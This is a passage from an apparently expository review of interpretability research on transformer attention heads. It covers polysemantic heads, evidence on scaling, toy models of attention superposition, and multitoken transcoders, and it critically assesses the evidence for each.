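One of them was the line width head. Earlier work at Anthropic had studied it on a single task, working out how long the current line of text is. On ordinary text, it also attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front. These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at.

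A head may process token pairs similarly even when they look different to a person. To check for this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the pairs that produced its largest outputs. They then plotted each set of vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat this as a hint, since the vectors could differ in ways that don't affect attention, and real differences could lie in directions that the plots leave out.

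Even in this clear case, the head's role was slightly narrower than the features involved suggested. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three digits, and the head appeared to handle all of them. When Luger and colleagues tested these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The examples had shown no sign of a cutoff, and the researchers give no reason for it.

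The answer selection head at first seemed to have even more jobs. Earlier work had identified it on multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct option and copies its label. But none of the texts that most strongly activated it contained a multiple-choice question. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text and when two speakers took turns in a dialogue, and a different set of features drove its attention each time.

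PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters. The head's output was also always a copy of the content at the attended token. It attended by matching a mark for "this content is relevant" with a mark for "about to produce content like that". The head's key weights also place features for different kinds of relevant content close together, whereas the same check on the line width head's year features found only other features about years.

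Their best guess is that the answer selection head has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest.

The third head attends mostly between places, people and teams. Its examples were puzzling. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team people most associate with him. Luger and colleagues tried sentences of their own and found that the head usually attends to the item that doesn't belong. For example, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

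They tested this on 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on which country a city is in, this would happen in about one sentence in five.

To explain how the head does this, Luger and colleagues compared its queries for countries with its keys for cities. They subtracted the average from each and measured cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite). A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relation. They call the mechanism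 same-set suppression.

The head behaved much less consistently on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that word, so the head was arguably still matching an odd one out with the set.

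When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so much of the original 0.87 must come from something other than Ivory Coast being a different country. The 98% result describes the head's behaviour on one kind of sentence, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. It is unknown whether the rest amounts to one further job, several or none.

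### When are two behaviours one job?

Both the line width head and the answer selection head did things on ordinary text that the original task hadn't shown. Luger and colleagues counted three jobs for the line width head and probably one for the answer selection head, based on whether each head processes the situations differently. This is a better test than whether a person would treat them differently. Multiple-choice questions and dialogues are different activities to us, but a head that handles both with the same weights and the same kind of output doesn't distinguish between them.

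Under this test, the "greater than" behaviour of successor heads may also be part of succession rather than a separate job. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for successor heads in an 18-layer model by passing numbers, letters, days and months through each head's OV circuit. In the best head, about 80% of these tokens most strongly promoted their successor. But "1" also promoted "3" and "4", and tokens almost always suppressed the earlier members of their own list. Because it does succession this way, a head like this will favour later years over earlier ones whenever it attends to a year. Acronym behaviour doesn't follow from succession in any obvious way, so it remains a better candidate for a separate job.

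Ameisen and Batson also tried to extract the roles automatically. They put each head's scores for these tokens in a list and applied independent component analysis, which expresses every list as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. One pattern was succession, another was copying, and a few others promoted or suppressed a whole category, such as all English number words. On this view, each head has a weight for every pattern, so its number of roles depends on how large a weight must be to count as a role.

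The count also depends on the method. Independent component analysis allows negative weights, so it treats copying a token and suppressing that token as the same pattern with opposite signs. Ameisen and Batson point out that a dictionary with only positive weights would list them as two patterns.

Some heads used in machine translation are also hard to count. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) covers several models with about one to nine billion parameters. The experiments strengthened individual heads' attention to particular relations between tokens and checked whether translation improved. Some heads helped with several unrelated relations, languages and grammatical problems. The paper calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs share a component that is useful for several tasks, which would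 make them more like the answer selection head than the line width head. However, the experiments show what a head can contribute when its attention is forced, and the head may not normally attend that way.

So a percentage of polysemantic heads means little without the rule for grouping behaviours. The clearest cases, such as the line width head, count as polysemantic under any sensible rule. The uncertainty is mostly about heads like 5.10, whose features are loosely related. If many of the 118 mixed heads in GPT-2 small are like 5.10, a broader rule could greatly reduce the survey's figure.

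### Do larger models have more polysemantic heads?

The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) states that polysemanticity "appears to increase with model scale" because larger models pack more functions into each head. It gives no data or citation for this. The only polysemantic head it mentions is head 1.4 of the four-layer transformer, and one head in one model can't show a trend across model sizes.

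The closest thing to a measurement suggests the opposite. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, classified the heads of six models without running text through them. They multiplied each head's OV matrix by the model's embedding matrix on one side and its output matrix on the other. This produces a large table for each head, showing how strongly it would promote every possible output token for each source token.

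They then checked the table against 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head gets the pair "France" and "Paris" right if "Paris" is among the ten tokens it promotes most for "France", or among the top 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if it gets at least 15% of the pairs right, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with random ones. A head that suppresses the right answers also counts as implementing the relation.

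The 20 relations fall into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. Elhelo and Geva report how many of the heads with at least one relation had relations from more than one category.

| Model | Parameters | Heads in more than one category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1.5 billion | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 20% |
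| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models get larger, with Llama-3.1-8B as an exception. They suggest this may be due to its design, in which groups of heads use the same keys and values. But the share doesn't change in either of the table's two comparisons within a family. The whole decline comes from comparing families that also differ in training data, vocabulary and design. The figures contradict the idea that polysemanticity rises steeply with size, but they are weak evidence that it falls.

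The method also ignores where heads attend, and it can only detect jobs that map one token to another, so it would miss a head that measures the width of a line. Translating into both French and Spanish counts as one job, because both relations are in the same category. If the heads of a large model do more things outside the list of 20, the measured share could fall while the true number of jobs per head rises.

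Within those limits, the classification matches what the heads do. When Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia-12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90%. When they removed the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, accuracy on comparatives fell from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on the control tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%, even though the classification linked few of the removed heads to those tasks. Either these heads have jobs that the classification missed, or removing so many heads damages the model in general.

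Two other studies compare models of different sizes within the Pythia family, though neither counts the roles of a head. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that larger models use more heads for the same task, with several filling the same role. It concludes that heads don't necessarily become more specialised as models get larger. The reported increase is in the number of heads per job, which can grow whether or not each head does more jobs.

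*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares how attention heads in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M help determine the meaning of ambiguous words. The heads in the smaller model were sensitive to small changes in the sentences and may be doing something more basic than disambiguation. Those in the larger model were less sensitive, so they are better candidates for a general disambiguation role. If they do have that role, each has a broader job than the heads in the smaller model, but not necessarily more than one job. The experiments also leave open whether these heads respond to ambiguous words in particular or help interpret any word.

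There is no strong theoretical reason to expect heads in larger models to have either more roles or fewer, because a larger model has more heads as well as more to do. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes small transformers that had to track several independent hidden variables at once. In some, each head specialised in one variable, while in others a head contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the statistics of the data and the course of training. Parameter count alone may therefore be the wrong basis for comparison, and a fair test would have to count roles by the same rule in several sizes of the same model family.

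## Why would a model spread one behaviour over several heads?

When a model has more jobs than heads, each head can do several jobs, and every job can still stay inside one head. The reason a model would split a single job so that no head does it alone is less obvious. Researchers have studied this mainly in toy models, which are tiny networks trained on invented tasks. The researchers wrote the rules behind the data, so they can compare those rules with what the heads do. They presented two of these models as examples of attention superposition but later had doubts about both.

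### One source token, several right answers

The earliest of these tasks used skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if token A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" likely, as in "keep the date in mind". One attention head can implement this rule. Its QK circuit makes "in" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "mind" whenever the head attends to "keep".

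The head makes errors if it must also follow another rule, that "keep" and "at" predict "bay". It has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but its OV circuit receives only the source token, "keep", so it writes the same thing both times. To get both phrases right, it has to promote "mind" and "bay" together, which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues pointed out such errors in 2021. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes to prevent them with a form of attention that scores three tokens together instead of two.

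In Anthropic's May 2023 toy model, all the rules conflicted in this way. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams, all starting with the same token, appeared more often than chance. They called these rules OV-incoherent because the right output depends on the token the head attends from, which the OV circuit gets no information about. When there were more rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

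Spreading a behaviour over several heads can help because the prediction depends only on the sum of the heads' outputs. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a set of numbers that fits three tasks into two heads, and the same numbers work for skip-trigrams. Suppose that when 0 appears earlier in the text, the current tokens 1, 2 and 3 should predict 4, 5 and 6 respectively. When head X attends to 0, it adds 2, −2 and 1 to the logits of 4, 5 and 6. When head Y attends to 0, it adds −2, 2 and 1. A head that doesn't attend to 0 adds nothing.

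| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | Y | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | X and Y | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The right token has the highest logit in every row. From token 3, X alone would predict 4 and Y alone would predict 5, but together their errors cancel out and leave 6, so neither head implements the rule for 6 by itself. The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of heads, because each rule needs only its own combination of heads. Four heads have 15 combinations, and with suitable outputs each one can give a different token the highest logit.

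A researcher who examined only X would conclude that it promotes 4 and would probably dismiss its weaker effect on 6. For this reason, Anthropic warned against studying heads in isolation.

### The algorithm that Anthropic had missed

The May update didn't explain how the trained heads worked. In July, Anthropic reported an algorithm that can implement many OV-incoherent rules with zero loss. One head promotes a prediction, and the other cancels it unless 0 has occurred.

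If the promoting head adds 10 to the matching logit, the two heads write the following.

| Text | Promoting head | Cancelling head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 on 4 | nothing | +10 on 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 on 5 | nothing | +10 on 5 |
| 1, no earlier 0 | +10 on 4 | −10 on 4 | 0 |
| 2, no earlier 0 | +10 on 5 | −10 on 5 | 0 |

This avoids the limit on the OV circuit because the promoting head reads the current token itself. A rule for token 3 would need only one more entry in each head's OV matrix, not a third head.

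The July algorithm has only two operations, "promote" and "cancel unless 0 is present", and there are two heads to do them, so the heads don't have to share. This removes the basis of the earlier argument for superposition, which was that the heads had to share rules because there were more rules than heads.

The correction doesn't fully explain the trained models, where each head took a subset of the rules instead. Each head could be promoting outputs for its own rules and cancelling outputs for the other head's, which would fit this result. For example, a head's OV matrix could turn token 1 into +10 on 4 and token 2 into −10 on 5. Such a head would look confusing, but a short description would still cover it. Anthropic didn't say whether the trained heads worked this way.

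Adhikari (2025) trained small transformers on a simplified version of the name task and found a similar pair of heads (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*). Each sequence contains two names and then repeats one, and the model has to predict the other. A one-layer model with a single head gave each name a probability of about 50%. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't promote a name in one position and suppress the same name in another.

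With two heads, the model was always right. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names, and the other roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Adding these outputs cancels the wrong name and doubles the right one, though only approximately, because the subtracting head also wrote partly in the direction of the sum. Adhikari calls this a division of labour. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well by composing its heads, so the task doesn't require two heads in the same layer.

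### Ten answers from two heads

OV-incoherent rules are hard for one head because the right output depends on the destination token. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) looked for what they called an OV-coherent task, in which the destination token stays the same but the right output depends on a combination of source tokens.

In the task, a sequence of numbers ends in 0 and contains exactly two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which can be the same. The other tokens are noise. There are ten possible pairs, ignoring order, and each has its own correct answer. One-layer models with two heads learned to answer perfectly.

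Each head ranked the signal tokens and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. In one model, head 0 ranked them 2, 3, 4, 1 and head 1 ranked them 1, 4, 3, 2. Because the orders are reversed, the two heads always attend to different tokens when two different signal tokens are present.

The order also limits what the other signal token can be. If a sequence contains a 3 and a 4, head 0 attends to the 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it promotes the answers for the pairs 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1. Head 1 attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes the answers for 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

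Greenspan and Wynroe took this as an example of heads computing in superposition, but a comment under their post showed that a single head could do the whole task. It would attend equally to both signal tokens, so its output would be the average of what they write. Each token would give a score of 2 to the answer for every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that token twice. For a 3 and a 4, the right answer gets 2, the answers for 3-3 and 4-4 get 1.5, and no other answer gets more than 1. For two 3s, the right answer gets 3 and no other gets more than 2.

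This solution needs only four dimensions, one for each signal token, and each head in the example had five. Greenspan and Wynroe had also noticed that one head with at least four dimensions could solve the task. The critic objected that superposition means storing more features than there is room for, whereas here two heads shared a task that one could have done.

One of the two authors later replied that the post had been sloppy about superposition, and agreed that interference between heads that share a job isn't enough to count as superposition. The author still found some of the behaviour interesting. Two heads could solve the task with only one dimension each, when the simple one-head solution isn't available, and they still learned the reversed preferences when they had enough dimensions for the simple solution. So a model may spread a behaviour over several heads even when it has room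 for a simpler one-head solution, perhaps because training finds the spread-out solution more easily.

### What skip-trigrams leave out

Anthropic's May 2023 claim came from comparing the number of skip-trigrams with the number of heads. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer transformers without MLP layers as collections of skip-trigrams and simpler two-token rules. However, such a transformer can do things that no collection of these rules can.

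Suppose the first token of a text is *p* or *q*, the second is *r* or *s*, and the third is always a question mark. The next token is "yes" after *p r* and *q s*, and "no" after *p s* and *q r*. A skip-trigram lets one earlier token add a fixed amount to the logit of "yes" relative to "no". Call these amounts $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, and let $c$ be what the question mark contributes by itself. The rules would have to satisfy

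$$c+p+r>0,\quad c+q+s>0,\quad c+p+s<0,\quad c+q+r<0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2c+p+q+r+s>0$, and adding the last two gives $2c+p+q+r+s<0$. No set of skip-trigrams can do both.

Two heads can solve the task by using the softmax. The first attends to *q* if it is present and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to the next token, writing "yes" for *r* and "no" for *s*. The second attends to *p* if it is present and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to the next token, writing "no" for *r* and "yes" for *s*. The first head therefore handles texts that start with *p*, and the second handles those that start with *q*. The softmax makes a head attend less to other tokens when it attends more to one, an effect that skip-trigrams leave out.

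The task is a version of XOR ("one or the other, but not both"). *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) credits Viswanathan with observing that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute XOR. So some behaviours need two heads, even though each head has a clear role of its own.

In a footnote, the critic of Greenspan and Wynroe called Anthropic's May result a cautionary tale and blamed it on the habit of thinking in skip-trigrams. If researchers analyse a model in units it doesn't use, even a simple solution will look distributed.

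The same critic's post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example with neurons. A small network trained to multiply two numbers can use the identity $xy = \tfrac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$. Its neurons look polysemantic because they respond to both $x$ and $y$, even though the network has more than enough neurons for its two inputs. The neurons make sense once a researcher looks for $x+y$ and $x-y$.

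The post also notes that training often ends in a messy solution that is almost as good as a clean one. That may be why Anthropic's trained heads divided the rules so messily.

A similar reversal happened in work on neurons. A toy network by Braun and colleagues had to compute more functions than it had neurons, which seemed to require superposition, until Bhagat and colleagues showed that it didn't compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains the same kind of network with errors raised to the fourth power instead of squared, which penalises large errors more, and argues that this version does compute in superposition. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether a toy model computes in superposition.

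### Five known features in two heads

In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly presented an Anthropic toy model that avoids the problem of choosing units. They started with five attentional features, each defined as one head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and asked how a model would fit them into two heads.

They gave the five heads random OV weights and kept them fixed. For each training example, they generated random residual stream vectors for several tokens and a random attention pattern for each head. The patterns and the OV weights were sparse, with most entries zero. To get the target, they computed the output of all five heads and applied a ReLU.

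The model gets the five attention patterns and learns a mixing matrix that combines them into two. The same matrix combines the five OV circuits into two. The model then runs these two heads and applies a ReLU, and training reduces the squared difference between the output and the target.

A little algebra shows why this resembles ordinary superposition. Let $m_i$ be the pair of numbers that says how much of feature $i$ goes into each of the two heads. Before the ReLU, the output at position $t$ is

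$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\,(m_i\cdot m_j)\sum_s A^i(t,s)\,W_{OV}^j\,x_s.$$

When $i=j$, the term is one of the original features. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the term combines the attention pattern of one feature with the OV circuit of another, so the model moves the wrong information. The strength of each error is the dot product $m_i \cdot m_j$, which is also how much ordinary features interfere when they are packed into too few dimensions. If the vectors $m_i$ for the five pairs were unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, the errors would have strengths of 0.31 and −0.81.

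Jermyn, Olah and Conerly plotted the five pairs as points in a plane and found a geometry much like that in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also found that the OV circuits had to be sparse, since dense ones mostly showed no sign of superposition. They don't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. An error does little damage when the OV circuit is sparse, because it changes only a few entries of the output and the ReLU removes any that end up negative, whereas with dense circuits every error affects almost every entry. Sparse attention patterns also help, because few features are then active for the same pair of tokens.

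This is better evidence than the skip-trigram models because random OV circuits leave no obvious way to redescribe five features as two operations. But the set-up assumes that attentional features exist. It also leaves out half of what a head does, because the attention patterns are supplied and the model doesn't have to produce them with a QK circuit and a softmax. A combined pattern can contain negative weights, which a real head can't have. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multitoken transcoders on a real language model. This tool forms its attention patterns in the same way.

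### When heads run short

Another toy model shows what happens when an attention layer with a real softmax has too few heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes models that are given a few example inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for a new input. In one experiment, a model did this for two separate tasks at once. With four heads, each task had its own pair of heads. With three, at least one head had to serve both tasks, which the paper calls superposition.

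The comparison between three and four heads is more convincing than the skip-trigram models because the tasks are separate by design. The model keeps them apart when it has enough heads, so the effect of having too few is clear. Some of the small transformers that had to track several independent hidden variables also shared heads in this way.

Two theoretical results help explain why heads might be in short supply. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* considers two tasks that a single head with a linear classifier can easily support separately, and proves that one head can't support both at once unless its value vectors have many dimensions or it computes with high precision. Adler's result on interference also favours dividing relations among many small heads, though heads that are too small fail because their rank is too low. Both results are reasons to use several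 heads for several jobs, but they don't imply that any one job should be split between heads.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a possible case of superposition in a small trained transformer that wasn't designed to show it. On average, the attention that heads in the second layer paid to the correct token levelled off at around 0.8, short of full attention. Making one head's attention more exact often made the whole model worse. This suggests that the heads depend on each other's imperfections, but the paper calls the evidence preliminary. Heads that had only learned to correct one another's errors would probably behave the same way.

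### Giving each rule its own head

If a rule is spread over several heads in a layer, a replacement layer with more heads might implement it in one dedicated head. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin and colleagues tried this on skip-trigrams like those in Anthropic's May 2023 model. They trained a new attention layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the original layer's outputs.

Each new head has a gate for every pair of tokens, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weight. A penalty discourages opening the gates of several heads for the same pair. One fully open gate incurs a smaller penalty than four gates that are each a quarter open, so training favours handling each pair with a single head. The researchers also kept the size of the value and output weights constant. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the gates tiny and the weights large enough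 to compensate.

They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the model still predicted the right token after they zeroed any or all of the other heads. In an original model with four heads and five rules, four of the rules each belonged to one head and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the gated layer, which had eight heads, each of the five rules belonged to one head. The method also worked for three rules in two heads, for four rules in three heads and for models with weights set by hand.

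This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test only uses texts in which the rule applies. In the July algorithm, the promoting head would pass the test for every rule, since the cancelling head writes nothing when 0 is present. But without the cancelling head, the model would predict 4 after every 1, even in texts with no 0. So a rule can appear to belong to one head even though the model needs two heads to apply it correctly.

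Mathwin and colleagues didn't work out how their original trained models combined heads, although they noticed that the attention patterns didn't match the neat scheme of overlapping heads. They also didn't compare the gated layer extensively with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads alone might explain part of the improvement. Unlike a researcher studying a language model, they knew the rules in advance.

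The penalty applies only when several heads attend from the same token to the same source, so it might have no effect on Greenspan and Wynroe's heads, which usually attend to different sources. A comment under the post points out that the penalty also can't affect sharing between layers.

The same comment describes information that is too big for one head. Suppose there are three kinds of information, and each needs the dimensions of two heads. Three heads can carry all three kinds in overlapping pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 1), while six heads could carry each kind in a separate pair. Two heads are active at a time in either case, so the penalty doesn't favour separate pairs.

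### From toy models to language models

Toy models show that a network can spread a behaviour over several heads, and that this can help when there are more tasks than heads and the tasks rarely overlap. This doesn't establish that language models do so, because in a toy model the researchers choose how many heads there are and which tasks they must share.

A language model also has options that most of these toy models lack. It has MLP layers, so a head could record that "keep" has occurred, and a neuron could then promote "mind" only when the current token is "in". Its heads also have far more dimensions than most toy heads, so several jobs can fit into one head along separate directions.

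Early searches in language models didn't find a clear case. Greenspan and Wynroe first looked for combinations of Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, but they switched to a toy model because the task was an awkward mixture of simple and complicated. *Summing Up the Facts*, which grew out of a similar search, suggests that a circuit's name movers and the heads that make the right name less likely might be a single unit.

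The researchers studied how models recall facts, such as which sport Tom Brady plays. Models probably know many more kinds of facts than they have heads, so combining heads could greatly reduce the number they need. But the scheme with heads X and Y requires the context to determine which heads are active. For facts, the question would have to control which heads extract information about Brady. The researchers found that the question had too little control for the scheme to work.

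## Do learned sparse features fit inside single heads?

Researchers can look for behaviours spread across several heads in a real language model by learning sparse features for a whole attention layer, ignoring the boundaries between heads. They then check whether each feature belongs to one head. If every behaviour has its own head, nearly all the features should fit inside single heads. If many don't, either some behaviours are spread across heads or the method has combined things that are separate in the model.

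### Two early candidates

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature for questions that begin with "Which" that draws on three heads in one layer. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder for the second layer (layer 1) of GELU-2L, a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer, and it makes the model more likely to predict a question mark. "Which" tokens account for over half of the feature's variation, and over 95% when it is strongly active, so the three heads seem to move the same information.

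The same SAE also has features that belong almost entirely to one head. One of them predicts "board" when "board" followed the current token earlier in the text, and 94% of its variation comes from head 1.6, an induction head.

But the "Which" heads don't all attend in the same way. In a text with two "Which" tokens, head 1.7 attended mostly to the later one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The heads could have quite different conditions for attending that happen to pick out the same token. For example, one might attend to the first token of the sentence and another to the token after the last question mark, and both would attend to "Which" in a question that starts with it. The researchers didn't think they had enough evidence to decide whether the feature was in superposition.

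The second candidate was factual recall. In Pythia-2.8B, *Summing Up the Facts* describes three kinds of heads that respond to a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries. Mixed heads do both. A head counted as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its effect on the right answer came from the subject as from the rest of the question, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. The model answers "Italy" because all three kinds of heads promote it.

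The paper illustrates this with a model that must recognise multiples of 6. The model could give one point to even numbers and one to multiples of 3, and accept any total above 1.5. Neither part can do the task alone, but each is easy to describe. The same is true of the heads. For example, a subject head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt asks which country he is from. This is closer to division of labour than to attention superposition, which the researchers looked for but did not find.

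### How a multitoken transcoder works

A feature from an SAE trained on attention outputs isn't tied to particular heads, since different heads can supply it in different texts. It also shows only where information arrives. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues built multitoken transcoders (MTCs) to get features that each come with their own attention pattern. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reproduces the activations it receives. An MTC also moves information between tokens.

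Each feature $i$ works in three steps.

1. An encoder, much like an SAE's, reads the residual stream at every source token and computes how active the feature is there: $f_i(s) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x_s + b_i)$.
2. The feature mixes the attention patterns of the layer's heads into a pattern of its own, using a learned list of weights $m_{i,h}$ called a head loading vector. It then uses this pattern to carry its activations to each destination:

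$$g_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} P_i(t,s)\, f_i(s), \qquad P_i(t,s) = \sum_h m_{i,h}\, A^h(t,s)$$

3. A decoder writes $g_i(t)\,d_i$ at the destination, where $d_i$ is the feature's output direction. The sum over all features is the prediction.

Suppose a feature for "this token is *Which*" has a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads. If one head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Which" and the other puts 0.4 there, the feature arrives at 0.6 of its original strength.

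The mixture can also include an identity pattern, in which each token attends only to itself. This lets a feature imitate computation that doesn't move information between tokens. The other patterns come from the original model, so an MTC can show which heads carry a feature but not why those heads attend where they do.

Without the ReLU, the scheme would amount to writing the heads' OV matrices as

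$$W_{OV}^h \approx \sum_i m_{i,h}\, d_i e_i^\top.$$

This is the earlier sum of read and write directions, except that several heads can share a term. The toy model by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly mixed five features into two heads in the same way, so Jermyn and colleagues treat how well MTCs perform on a real model as indirect evidence about attention superposition.

MTCs with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer transformer, learned many features with readable attention patterns. One attended to anything that broke a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings.

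A common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for, but suggest they may detect changes from one token to the next.

### One head per feature

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version of the MTC in which each feature could use only the head where its loading was largest. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0) as the ordinary MTC. Its features were also harder to interpret. They attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the feature's usual pattern.

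Jermyn and colleagues called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. They presented all their results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The single-head version's worse result means little by itself, because any single-head MTC is also an ordinary MTC whose other loadings are zero. With perfect training, the ordinary version could never do worse. The size of the gap is more informative. If each of the model's features belonged to a single head, and training found those features, the restriction would not hurt performance. A gap of a factor of two to four therefore needs an explanation, but superposition is not the only possible one.

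Two heads might move the same information for unrelated reasons. For example, one head might copy a word after a match earlier in the text, while another copies a word when it is the subject of the sentence. Both have to read "this token is *cat*" and write something like "predict *cat*". An ordinary MTC can cover both heads with one feature, but the single-head version needs two. The activity penalty applies at the source token, before any information moves. If L0 also counts active features there, both features would count whenever the word is "cat", even if only one head attended to it. L0 could then double even though the heads have no role in common.

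The difference in readability is some evidence against this objection. If ordinary MTC features were often combinations of unrelated conditions, they should look more confusing than single-head features, but Jermyn and colleagues found the opposite. They judged this by inspecting features, though, and didn't report a score.

Redundancy is harder to rule out because it could explain both results. Suppose three heads attend to the same token for the same reason and copy the same information from it. One feature that loads on all three heads can describe them, while the single-head version may need three features to match their combined output.

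The shared feature would also look cleaner if each head had other jobs. For example, if two heads both put 0.6 of their attention on the right token, but each also puts 0.3 on a different irrelevant token because of another job, averaging the two patterns keeps the 0.6 and cuts each stray weight to 0.15. A feature tied to one head gets the full 0.3. So polysemantic heads with overlapping jobs could produce the whole result, even if each head's part in the shared job made sense by itself.

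This might even be why a model would develop such heads. If another role interferes with one head's contribution, the other heads probably won't suffer interference at the same time. Whether this arrangement counts as superposition depends on the definition. The stricter definition requires each head to contribute a share that the others don't, which the MTC comparison doesn't test.

### Does the dictionary create its own units?

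The sparsity penalty is lower when a dictionary uses one feature instead of two, so training favours merging things whether or not the model treats them as one. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) points out that the practical success of sparse dictionaries is not a direct test of the superposition hypothesis.

He et al. similarly count SAE features that draw on several heads as evidence for attention superposition only on the assumption that each SAE feature has a single meaning. About 25% of the units learned by their own method, Lorsa, are spread over several heads. This agrees with the MTC result, but Lorsa is also a sparse dictionary, so the same worry applies.

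Both kinds of MTC build their features from one reading direction and one writing direction, so that choice alone can't explain why one version did better in the single-head comparison. The mixing of attention patterns could explain it, because only the ordinary version can mix patterns. For example, the features that subtract the previous token from the current one could be part of how the model works, or they could be a compact way for the dictionary to summarise several heads that do separate things.

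As a control, researchers could train both versions on a model built so that every job has its own head, then on one with a few redundant heads, and measure the gap in each. If redundancy alone produced a two- to fourfold gap, the result from the 18-layer model would be weak evidence of superposition.

### Is the information tied to the condition for attending?

An attentional feature is a useful unit only if its condition for attending and the information it moves are linked in the model. Otherwise, it would be simpler to describe the features at each token and treat the heads as moving them wherever they attend.

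Jermyn and colleagues compared MTCs with two versions of this simpler description. In one, they took ordinary SAE features and moved each through whichever head carried it most in a given text. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner on the same texts, which the researchers took as weak evidence that the information and the condition are coupled. The comparison was uneven because the MTC features could combine heads, while the SAE features could switch heads from one text to the next.

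In the other comparison, both models used one head per feature. Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder purely as an SAE, so it learned nothing about how information moves, and then trained a single-head MTC decoder on top of it. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of a regular single-head MTC, and often attended broadly or mixed unrelated things. This model's tradeoff between L0 and error was somewhat better than the regular MTC's when L0 was low and error was high, but similar or substantially worse everywhere else.

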